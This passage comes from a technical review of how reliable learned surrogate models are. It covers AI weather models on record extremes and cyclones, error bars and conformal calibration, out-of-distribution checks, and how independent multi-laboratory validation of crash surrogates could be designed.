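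Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and two operational variants with HRES, ECMWF's conventional high-resolution solver. They defined a record as a value in a land grid cell beyond anything in ERA5 for that cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

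Across all weather, the learned models beat HRES on wind at nearly every forecast length, and GraphCast and FuXi beat it on temperature at most forecast lengths. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lower error at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest in short forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

The direction of the errors is more worrying than their size, because they would all lead a warning service to understate the danger. The learned models made hot records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak, and they predicted too few records of every kind. The errors also grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if the predictions were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had a much smaller bias. A crash surrogate with the same fault, trained on speeds up to 64 km/h,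 would predict roughly the damage of a 64 km/h crash at any higher speed.

The learned models also tended to mispredict the same records, so agreement between surrogates trained on the same data is weak evidence that any of them is right. The same is true of head models tuned on the same few cadavers.

Scoring a forecast only on record days can be misleading, because a model that added 3 degrees to every forecast would do well on days of record heat and badly on all the others. Zhang and colleagues added two checks for this problem. One counted false alarms as well as misses, and the other scored only the cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record. HRES did better than GraphCast on both, so the choice of days alone is unlikely to explain the result.

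### Newer models and record heat

A more serious objection is that the learned models in that study were trained on squared error, which pushes them toward the mean of the possible outcomes and so flattens rare peaks, as it does for crashes and brain strain. HRES forecasts one possible outcome, so it can show an extreme that a mean smooths away. A forecaster who issues warnings needs to know about a 10% chance of 42 °C, even when 36 °C is far more likely.

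Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore compared forecasts that give probabilities. They tested two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, both of which generate dozens of possible outcomes (an ensemble). The competitor was ECMWF's ensemble of 50 solver runs. They also corrected the solver's ensemble statistically, using its errors from 2018 and 2019, since weather services rarely issue raw output. They scored forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 with the Brier score,

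$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - o_i)^2$

where $q_i$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o_i$ is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the record happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Unlike an error calculated only on record days, this score penalises a model that predicts records too often.

For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the solver's ensemble by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Applying the simple statistical correction to the solver's ensemble improved it by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected ensemble forecast, and about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 forecast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of the solver's 50 runs from 12 hours earlier, while the learned models gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

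Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to struggle with record-breaking events too, since they learn from the same history. The new results don't support this for heat. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate, but the results show that any such limits don't currently make them worse than the solver's ensemble.

The choice of reference data strongly affected the results. Wessel and colleagues mostly used ECMWF's own analysis, the starting state of its high-resolution forecasts, as the reference. In 2022 this analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Scored against ERA5, the learned models were less accurate than the solver on records in the three-day forecasts, though they were still more accurate in forecasts half a day longer. An older version of GenCast,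 trained only on ERA5, beat the solver when scored against ERA5 and did worst of all when scored against the analysis. A learned model therefore looks best when the test data come from the same source as its training data.

The researchers then tested the models against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models again did better, improving the Brier score for records by 7% to 19%. But they also missed records, and the table gives the share that were hotter than every run in an ensemble.

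| Forecast | Against ECMWF's analysis | Against weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's ensemble | 39% to 45% | 62% to 63% |
| Learned models | 9% to 21% | 50% to 52% |

Half of the thermometer records were therefore more extreme than anything in the learned ensembles. Some of the difference comes from scale, because a grid cell is up to about 28 km across while a thermometer measures one spot, and the stations have their own records. But errors at single spots still matter, because that is where people live. A reader who saw only the first column would think that learned models had nearly solved the problem.

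There is less evidence on record cold and wind, since Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature and one year. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) covers wind, air pressure and rainfall by estimating how accurate each older model could be after the best possible statistical correction. On that measure, GraphCast beat HRES on records for every variable and forecast length considered, which shows that GraphCast's output contains useful information about records. But the score assumes an ideal correction, and forecasters have to fit theirs before knowing what will happen, so it may overstate the accuracy available in practice.

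### The strongest storms

Tropical cyclones provide a separate test, because experts estimate each storm's position and peak wind afterwards from aircraft, satellite and surface data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested learned models on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the path better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score for position.

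Its peak winds were too weak, and so were GenCast's, whereas ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The weak winds probably come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones. Both models were trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on ECMWF's newer analysis, which has stronger winds, but the predicted storms still resembled those in ERA5. The models had nonetheless learned the structure of a storm, since they nearly reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure (a rank correlation of −0.83 or −0.84, against −0.88 in the analysis).

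Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, fixed much of this by changing the training data. They trained Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of expert estimates for nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. They made design choices using storms from 2022, then tested the model on storms from 2023 to 2025. Three days ahead, its error in peak wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, the US weather agency's high-resolution solver for hurricanes. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

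WeatherNext Cyclones also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, in which a storm's peak wind rises by at least 30 knots in a day. Its score, the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events, was 0.5, up from just under 0.3. That still means one false alarm or missed event for every correct warning. A much simpler correction may work nearly as well. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes one that adjusts the output of an open learned weather model and made it competitive with the best intensity forecasts, including for rapid intensification.

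The US National Hurricane Center has since tested DeepMind's model on forecasts issued before the storms developed, scoring them against its own storm records by the rules it applies to every model. No crash or brain surrogate described so far has been tested this way. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in the Atlantic in 2025 the DeepMind model predicted positions slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. It was again more accurate than the center's position forecasts in 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The scoring is not wholly independent, since Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored the WeatherNext Cyclones paper, but the forecasts and the outcomes are public.

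The models did less well on peak wind in the strongest storms. Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, in 2025, and the official forecasts predicted rapid intensification better than the models did. One of the three, Hurricane Melissa, struck Jamaica with winds of 160 knots, equalling the strongest landfall on record in the Atlantic. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead, although the DeepMind model best predicted the storm's path. One storm proves little, and the human forecasters had the models' predictions to work from. But a surrogate with the lowest average error can still be the wrong one to rely on alone in the most dangerous case.

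Newer models now match solvers on heat records and storm paths, and specialised ones match them on average storm intensity. The evidence is not yet good enough to tell whether they also match solvers on the strongest storms or on record cold and wind.

### Learning from severe events elsewhere

These successes leave open whether learned models can predict events stronger than any in their training data, or only events like those they were trained on elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained a learned model, FourCastNet, without any Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and it failed to forecast Category 5 storms when tested on 20 of them from 2018 to 2023. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there, using what it had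 learned from the other oceans.

In the Dubai flood of April 2024, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km wide around the city. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm. The training data included similar weather systems that had produced as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers attribute the forecasts to translocation, meaning that the models applied what they had learned from those systems to Dubai, and found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker events. They did not retrain the models without the stronger storms, as they had with FourCastNet, so their explanation for Dubai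 is less certain. ECMWF's physics-based solver also forecast the event well, so the case does not show an advantage for learned models.

A surrogate may be able to predict a crash more severe than any simulated for a given vehicle if its training data include equally severe crashes of similar vehicles. This supports Mistral's strategy of training on many vehicles. But every run in Crashtral's training data is at the same speed, so that strategy cannot help it predict faster crashes.

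### What new sites and rare events reveal

Tests at new sites and tests on rare events find different errors. New sites exposed errors that came from the models' training data. The coronary network's errors appeared only when doctors compared it with pressure-wire measurements, and the learned ensembles' shortfall on record heat more than doubled when researchers checked them against thermometers instead of an analysis. The Worcester group's brain network also lost accuracy when it was trained on one source of impacts and tested on another. A large enough set of ordinary measurements would have revealed all of these errors, without any unusual event.

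Only severe events exposed the soft ceiling in weather forecasts. GraphCast outperformed HRES over 2020 as a whole, and testing on more ordinary days or more locations would only have strengthened that impression. The coronary and heat-flux results provide little evidence about this kind of error. An artery cannot be more than completely blocked, and developers can simulate cases close to that limit. Cross-validation on the heat-flux data takes test and training points from the same collection, so it seldom tests conditions more extreme than those the model has seen.

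Both kinds of test would miss some errors. Adding sites does not help if they all use the same flawed reference. A model whose cyclone winds were too weak would have matched ERA5 in any ocean and any storm, and only the separate record of observed cyclones showed the error. Patients whom doctors never send for a pressure measurement don't appear in any hospital's results. No measurements exist yet of events more severe than any on record.

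The retraining experiment with FourCastNet is the nearest substitute for that last kind of test. A crash team could do the same with little extra work by training a surrogate only on runs below, say, 58 km/h and testing it on the faster ones. Because the solver would still be the reference, the test would show whether the surrogate underpredicts severity beyond its training range, but not whether the solver is wrong at high speed.

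## Whether uncertainty estimates and run-time checks catch the remaining errors

Engineers can't test a surrogate in advance on every design or every kind of crash, so specialists in credibility assessment also want it checked during use. The surrogate gives an error bar with each prediction, and engineers send cases with wide bars or unfamiliar inputs to the solver. Published tests support this approach for inputs like the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the checks have missed many large errors, and a check calibrated on solver output cannot detect the solver's own error.

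### Error bars from disagreement

An ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

Dropout sampling gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network, so it takes one training run instead of the ten needed for an ensemble of ten networks. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal signals at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on and run the same case 50 times, they get 50 slightly different predictions.

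Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, tested uncertainty estimates for surrogate models of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The solver simulated 90 combinations of two sheet thicknesses, 85 for training and five for testing. For the five test beams, Chavare checked how often the solver's displacement at one point on the beam fell within a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean prediction, at 101 moments in the crash. A well-calibrated band would contain about 95% of the solver's values. The band estimated with dropout contained all of them. It was 13 to 15 mm wide on average, against a peak displacement of about 180 mm, and was widest for the beam with the largest error.

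That is encouraging but limited evidence. Neighbouring moments in one crash have similar errors, so the 505 comparisons amount to little more than five independent ones. Only the thicknesses varied, so the test does not show how the band would change for a beam of a different shape.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison at NVIDIA on simulated cars, wing sections and crashes. One of the methods was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. On the car aerodynamics data, all three methods generally gave higher uncertainty where the error against the solver was larger. The best method depended on the data set and on what the engineers wanted to know.

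Tangsali and colleagues also explain why the error bars can stay narrow on an unfamiliar design. Ensembles and dropout do not compare a new input with the training data, so if every network makes the same mistake, the error bar is narrow around a wrong prediction. The Gaussian process measures how far a new input is from the training data, but it does so using the network's internal representations of the inputs. If the network represents a new shape much like a familiar one, the distance is small and the uncertainty stays low. The National Academies committee had the same concern about flags for unfamiliar inputs.

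Error bars at individual points also don't determine the error bar for a quantity of interest that depends on several points. Suppose the predicted positions of a car's pillar and floor tunnel each have an uncertainty of 5 mm. The uncertainty in the gap between them is about 7 mm if the two errors are unrelated, zero if they are identical and 10 mm if they are opposite. An engineer with an ensemble can avoid this problem by calculating the gap from each network's predictions and using the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

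### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses errors on past cases to build an interval with a stated success rate. Ito and colleagues put 95% intervals around predicted pedestrian injury measures in this way, so that designers could send designs near a safety limit back to the solver. For a surrogate that predicts survival space, with a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Set aside $m$ solver runs that played no part in training, for example 99.
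2. Predict the survival space in each run and record the absolute error against the solver.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Find the error at position $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate, here 0.10, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs, $k$ is 90.
5. If the 90th smallest error is 14 mm, report every new prediction as plus or minus 14 mm.

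If a new design comes from the same mix of designs as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is therefore at least 90%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. The method needs at least 9 runs for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

The guarantee no longer holds when the new design comes from a different mix of cases, such as a new body style or a faster crash. It can also fail when engineers search for the best design. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good sills, the top-ranked prediction was about 16 mm too high on average. A 90% interval for those errors would extend about 8 mm either side of the prediction, so it would almost certainly miss the solver's value for that sill, even though the intervals covered 90% of the 1,000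 sills.

Coverage also depends on which runs the engineers set aside for calibration. Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, trained networks on simulated cars and tested them on 50 others, with solver output as the reference. Before calibration, intervals meant to contain the drag coefficient 90% of the time did so 82.4% of the time, and calibration raised this to 88.4%. Across repeated calibrations with different random sets of cars, coverage averaged 89.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points. Pooling errors from cross-validation on all 400 training cars cut the standard deviation to 3.1 points.

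### Good coverage on average, poor coverage at the peaks

The 90% coverage is an average, so it can hide local failures, as an average error can. Suppose a field has 10,000 points, of which 9,500 are calm and 500 lie in high-gradient regions. If the intervals cover 92.1% of the calm points but only 50% of the others, they miss about 750 calm points and 250 high-gradient ones, and overall coverage is still 90%.

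If the errors are normally distributed and one interval width applies everywhere, these numbers arise when errors in the high-gradient regions are typically 2.6 times as large as elsewhere, which would not make the surrogate extreme.

Calibration can make uncertainty estimates worse in the important region. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) describes surrogates for particle-collision calculations whose uncertainty intervals were too wide for common outcomes and too narrow for rare, high-mass ones. Conformal calibration narrowed all the intervals, which corrected those for common outcomes but made the surrogates more overconfident about the rare ones.

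Jia and colleagues found a similar gap between cars. They trained the network to predict the likely size of its own error at each point and scaled the intervals to match. The intervals covered 90.1% of surface-pressure points over all 50 cars, but coverage was below 90% for 19 of them. Some cars are bound to fall below the average, so that count is less worrying than the roughly one car in twenty with coverage below 85%.

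The team then calibrated by car. For each calibration car, they found the scaled error that 90% of its points stayed below, and took the value that 90% of these per-car errors stayed below. Only 4 of the 50 test cars fell below 90% coverage, but the intervals were 13% wider. The wider intervals are worth accepting for an engineer who has to judge one car at a time. But a car with 90% of its points covered can still have every point along one edge outside its interval.

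Engineers who want reliable intervals at the peaks have to calibrate each region separately, running the five steps once on low-gradient points and once on high-gradient points. In the example above, this would make the interval 2.4 times as wide in the high-gradient regions and about 6% narrower elsewhere. An interval of ±14 mm would become ±34 mm at the folds and ±13 mm in the flat panels.

### What region-specific calibration costs

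Every region needs enough calibration cases of its own. Mesh points don't count as separate cases, so a hundred simulated car crashes with 280,000 mesh points each provide only a hundred cases. With 99 cases, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with nine cases, the minimum, it differs by about 9 points.

The number of solver runs needed rises quickly when the region is a rare kind of event. If 5% of designs fold sideways, a team needs about 2,000 runs to collect 99 of them, ten times as many as SEAT ran for its whole study. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes the same problem in aircraft, where specific parts of the structure often have few data points, and proposes a method that gives useful guarantees with less data. The local method in the particle-physics study came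 close to its target coverage everywhere except among the rare, extreme cases, where data were scarce.

Teams should at least measure coverage by region before relying on average coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes separate scores for too much and too little coverage, so that wide intervals in calm areas cannot offset narrow ones at the peaks.

### The solver's own error stays outside the interval

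An interval calibrated on solver runs predicts where the solver's answer would fall. Suppose the solver overstates survival space by 20 mm in every crash of a certain type, and the surrogate's errors against the solver average zero, with a 90% interval of ±10 mm. If those errors are normally distributed, the interval contains the solver's value 90% of the time and the real value about 5% of the time. More solver runs would make the interval more precise but would not correct the solver's 20 mm error.

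An ensemble has the same limitation, because every network in it was trained on output from the same solver. If the solver leaves out tearing, all the networks predict that the sill holds, so the error bar is narrow.

Some developers acknowledge this limit. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a surrogate for how quickly the hot gas in a fusion reactor drifts out of position. Across the test set, the surrogate's error rose steadily with the spread among the predictions of its five networks. But the uncertainty intervals leave out errors in the physics model, the reactor vessel model and the simulated data for SPARC, the newer of the two reactors studied.

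The conformal procedure works equally well with measurements. If the calibration errors are differences between prediction and crash test, the interval also covers the solver's error. Nine crashed cars would be enough for a 90% interval, and 19 for a 95% interval. Those cars must also come from the same mix of designs and crashes that engineers want to predict, which is a harder condition to meet.

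### A validation pipeline for aircraft stress

The most complete attempt to combine these methods in one procedure comes from a collaboration between Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certification*, which a journal published in 2025, set out ten steps:

1. Collect data that cover the inputs the model will face.
2. Check that the split into training and test data is fair.
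3. Choose a network and train it.
4. Calculate overall scores, such as mean absolute error and R².
5. Examine the full distribution of errors, including the extremes.
6. Look for inputs where the errors are larger.
7. Look for outputs where the errors are larger.
8. Find out which inputs the predictions rely on, by shuffling one at a time and measuring how much the error grows.
9. Improve the model and the data, and define where the model applies.
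10. Build an interval around each prediction and test its coverage on fresh data.

The second step checks for near-copies, which probably inflated the cross-validation scores of the Worcester brain network and the heat-flux models. The procedure measures the distance from each test point to its nearest training point and compares it with the usual distances between training points. A test point that is unusually close is nearly a copy, and one that is unusually far away is isolated. At least 95% of test points must be neither. The test data therefore tend to resemble the training data, so passing every later step validates a surrogate only within the range of its training data.

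In the case study, the network predicts how far parts of a fuselage are from failing, expressed as reserve factors from 0 (extreme risk) to 5. It takes 26 inputs, mostly loads and positions, and covers six ways a part can fail. For one of these, it reached an R² of 0.999 on about a million test points. Lacasa and colleagues do not compare the reference values with physical tests.

The later steps revealed problems that score did not show. Most errors were smaller than 0.01, but very large errors were far more common than a normal distribution would predict, and some of them made a part look safer than it was. Errors were also much more scattered on a few of the stringers, the lengthwise stiffeners inside the fuselage skin. The scatter was larger at high reserve factors, where it is less dangerous because those parts are far from failing. Lacasa and colleagues recommend training on relative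 error, which gives more weight to parts close to failure.

They suggest three ways to decide whether a new case lies inside the domain of applicability:

| Check | A case passes if | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Every input lies between its lowest and highest training values | Ignores unfamiliar combinations |
| Convex hull | Its inputs are a weighted average of training inputs | Slow with many inputs, and blind to gaps inside the hull |
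| Error classifier | A second model predicts a small error | Has few large errors to learn from |

If a team trains only on thin sills of strong steel and thick sills of weak steel, a thin sill of weak steel passes the range check although nothing like it was in the training data. The convex hull check would reject it. The paper gives no figures for how many errors any of the three checks caught, so this part of the pipeline is still a proposal.

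Lacasa and colleagues build one interval from all the errors, one that depends on the output and one for each input. In the final step, they keep only the range that all the intervals share and call this "the most conservative approach". This mistake matters for safety, because an overlap can never be wider than the intervals that form it. If one interval runs from −4 to +4 and another from −6 to +3, the overlap runs from −4 to +3, while a cautious engineer would want −6 to +4. They report coverage of about 95% for the separate intervals but do not report it for the overlap, where it must be equal or lower.

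The pipeline is still a clear improvement on reporting an R² of 0.999, because it shows which parts of the aircraft have the largest errors. But it depends on having about a million test points, enough to examine errors by region. A crash team with 25 test cars could not divide its data so finely.

### A validity check in unfamiliar geology

Checks for unfamiliar inputs need to be tested on inputs that really are unfamiliar. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (Chung, Lockwood and Caers, 2026) provides such a test from mineral exploration. An aircraft sends out a magnetic field and switches it off, which sets up currents underground. The currents fade more slowly in conductive rock than in resistive rock, and a receiver records the signal at 15 moments. The surrogate predicts that signal from a three-dimensional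 model of the rock, a calculation that takes the solver about 39 seconds.

The team trained five networks on simulated geology from the Capricorn region of Western Australia. They measured how far the five predictions differed in each case and set the alarm at the level that 95% of familiar validation cases stayed below. Any case above that level goes to the solver. They then tested the networks, without further training, on simulated geology from four other regions, and measured the errors against the solver's results.

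| Region | Cases flagged | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Capricorn (familiar) | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Wisconsin | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Denmark | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Zeeland, Netherlands | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Seward Peninsula, Alaska | 32.8% | 67.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the check flags only the regions with poor predictions, and that is right for whole regions. A team that saw a third of its cases flagged would know something was wrong with the surrogate in Alaska.

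For single cases, the check did much worse. It raised no alarm on two-thirds of the Alaskan cases, which the surrogate would have handled alone. If the 67.7% error is a median over cases, like the paper's other regional errors, at least a quarter of the unflagged cases had errors that large or larger. The Alaskan geology contains small, highly conductive bodies, which mining companies look for and smooth training data rarely include.

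As the five networks became more accurate, their predictions also became more alike, and the correlation between their disagreement and their error fell from 0.485 to −0.014, after allowing for the height of the aircraft. A developer who improves an ensemble therefore has to test again whether disagreement still signals error.

On the real Capricorn survey, the check flagged none of the roughly two million measurements taken at heights within the training range. The team separately compared predicted signals with measured ones and found that 63 of 190 flight lines did not match the geology it had assumed. The check was unlikely to detect this mismatch because it examines the candidate rock models, all of which came from the assumed geology. Engineers who use a surrogate only on designs cannot compare predictions with measurements until they build something.

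### Missed failures and the cost of using the solver

Other tests show that how well a check works depends on the type of error. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a check on a network that replaced part of a larger simulation. The check measured how far each input lay from the training data. For errors large enough to make the simulation fail, its AUC was 0.996, so it almost always ranked them above harmless cases. For small errors that build up over time, the AUC was 0.66, only modestly better than guessing. Car-crash surrogates that predict each time step from the last can also build up small errors, and the predicted car may look plausible throughout.

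*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) measured how many of the worst 1% of errors could be caught by flagging predictions where the members of an ensemble disagreed. For some types of network, flagging less than 20% of predictions caught more than 80% of these errors, but other types needed far more flags to catch as many. Even with the better networks, up to one in five of the worst errors would go unflagged, which might be acceptable for ranking designs but not for approving one.

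The time a surrogate saves also depends on how often the solver still has to run. In the simulation study, the check typically sent 96.8% of cases to the solver because the simulation kept moving outside the training data. The check took about 39% as long as the work it was meant to save, so that part of the simulation took 136% of its original time, and the whole program ran slightly slower than it did without the surrogate.

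That is an extreme case, but any fallback to the solver limits the speed-up. If 20% of cases go to the solver, the whole set can't run more than five times as fast, however quick the surrogate is. Sending back 5% of designs would cut SEAT's speed-up from as much as 20,000 times to at most 20. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), which proposes an error map to catch silent failures at shocks and contacts, tests policies that send 10% to 50% of cases to the solver, which limits the speed-up to between two and ten times. Such gains are still well worth having in early design, but a team under time pressure has a reason to raise the alarm threshold so that fewer cases go to the solver.

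Some checks need neither a solver run nor a measurement. For example, if an engineer mirrors a symmetric problem from left to right, the prediction should mirror too. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) reports a surrogate with a typical single-step error of 2.2% that violated such a symmetry by roughly an order of magnitude. For aviation, *Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Certification Using Symbolic Regression* (2025) proposes that experts set physical limits and engineers prove that the model stays within them between test points. This is practical only for models compact enough to write as a formula. Both kinds of check can prove that a surrogate is wrong but not that it is right, because it can make any error that preserves the symmetry or stays within the limits.

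Engineers can also restrict where they use the surrogate. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) found that an ensemble's error was about 2.7 times as large outside the training distribution as inside it. The design search therefore had a separate limit on how far it could move from the training data, whatever error the ensemble predicted. This limit is cruder than an error bar and will exclude some good wings, but it does not depend on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong, which they often failed to do in the Alaskan test.

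## What independent multi-site validation would need to show

Error bars calibrated on solver runs leave out the solver's own error, so engineers eventually have to compare a surrogate with physical tests. A study at several laboratories could settle much of the disagreement between car makers, credibility specialists and the cautious camp. None of the crash or brain surrogates described so far has been tested this way, but nuclear engineers, soil engineers and medical statisticians have each worked out parts of how to design such a study.

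### A fixed use and a frozen model

The organisers would begin by writing down the context of use. Suppose a car maker wants a surrogate to find the pole position that leaves the driver the least space in a side impact, so that the company can crash a real car with the pole in that position. The study would cover one family of cars, a stated range of speeds and pole positions, and one quantity of interest, the smallest survival space at any moment of the crash. A good result would not justify trusting the surrogate's predictions of peak deceleration or its predictions for another type of body.

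The developer would then hand over one version of the surrogate and stop changing it. Medicine has the same rule for models that predict a patient's risk. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) define external validation as applying a model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting it to the new data.

The developer should freeze both the network and the scripts that turn a design file into its input, and an outside team should run those scripts, because differences in how people prepare inputs can affect the results. Workshops on car aerodynamics, where teams simulate the same car and compare the results with wind-tunnel data, show how much setup can matter. *Overview and Summary of the First Automotive CFD Prediction Workshop* reports that most participants used the same mesh and boundary conditions, and some the same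 program, yet their numerical settings may still have had a sizable effect. *Towards a Standardized Assessment of Automotive Aerodynamic CFD Prediction Capability* (Hupertz, Lewington and colleagues, 2022) reports that some simulations at the second workshop matched the measured flow very well, while others using almost identical methods gave very different predictions.

### Predictions before results

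The Liquefaction Experiments and Analysis Projects (LEAP) study how an earthquake makes waterlogged sand flow like a liquid. Laboratories spin a small model of the ground in a centrifuge, which makes it behave like a much deeper layer. *Liquefaction experiment and analysis projects (LEAP)* describes three rounds of predictions compared with tests at six facilities. Soil engineers classify predictions by what the predictor knew at the time. Type A predictors know only the planned shaking, type B predictors know the conditions each laboratory achieved but not what happened, and type C predictors have seen the results.

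Type B suits crash tests best. A car meant to hit a pole at 33 km/h may hit it at 32.4 km/h and slightly off target, so comparing the measurements with a prediction for the planned crash would attribute the laboratory's error to the surrogate. The laboratory should report the achieved speed, position and sheet thickness to an organiser, who collects the predictions before releasing any other measurements.

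Blind predictions also preserve mistakes that developers would otherwise correct quietly. In LEAP's 2017 round, one team badly underpredicted the water pressure in the sand and later found that it had chosen the wrong soil parameters. Its corrected results look better, but the original ones more fairly represent what an engineer would have received.

The closest precedent for learned models is the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark on critical heat flux. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) set out the tasks in advance, including predictions for a blind data set. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 institutions submitted 48 models, which predicted 560 measurements from four data sets outside the public collection.

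The rules must also cover cases where a model gives no answer. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) ran learned models inside a program that calculates flow around fuel rod bundles, and the program failed to converge in 72 of 4,935 cases. The study excluded those cases, which was reasonable for comparing methods. But about 85% of them had low flow rates, and roughly a quarter of all low-flow runs failed. If the context of use includes low flow, a validation study should count non-converged cases as failures.

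### Different laboratories and enough severe cases

A model's predictions can depend on the measuring equipment rather than on what is being measured. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients matched on age, weight, pain and similar factors, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the scan order.

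Each laboratory should use its own rig, sensors and staff. But if each one tests a different maker's car, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the laboratory or the car. A round robin, in which several laboratories run the same test, separates the two effects. *LEAP-UCD-2017*, from a committee of the international society for soil engineers (ISSMGE TC104), describes how nine centrifuge facilities in Europe, Asia and the United States each modelled the same 4-metre layer of sand on a 5-degree slope in 2017. The facilities varied the shaking and the density of the sand to measure how sensitive the response was to each.

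The facilities also needed a common way to compare sand density, which is hard to measure precisely. At the target density, a 1% error in density becomes a 6% error in relative density, which governs liquefaction. The organisers therefore sent out probes of identical design to push into the sand. Crash laboratories could similarly all crush the same reference beam. The results of the 24 LEAP tests are in a shared archive, *LEAP-UCD-2017 Experiments (Liquefaction Experiments and Analysis Projects)*, so later modellers can use them.

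Organisers also have to choose severe cases deliberately. If 5% of crashes are severe, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 of them. In the heat-flux benchmark, about 250 of the 560 blind measurements lay outside the training range, mostly because the tubes were wider than 16 mm. The models did well inside that range, but their errors grew markedly outside it, and on wide tubes the neural networks degraded more than models built from decision trees.

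Le Corre and colleagues also asked for predictions along ten "slices", in which one input varied and the others stayed fixed. The models disagreed widely wherever measurements were missing, even inside the training range. This check needs no experiments and could help organisers decide where to run them.

### Limits that take account of direction

In the pole example, the organisers might count a case as a failure if the surrogate overstates the survival space by more than 20 mm. They could allow a larger error when it understates the space.

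A limit on absolute error would not distinguish predictions that are too high, which are non-conservative, from predictions that are too low. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) compared six methods with measurements. In one test, two learned models had errors of 13.5% and 13.6%, but one predicted too high and the other too low. The model with the smallest error in nearly every test was also the most likely to predict too high. In five of the tests, the other five methods always predicted too low, while this model predicted too high in four.

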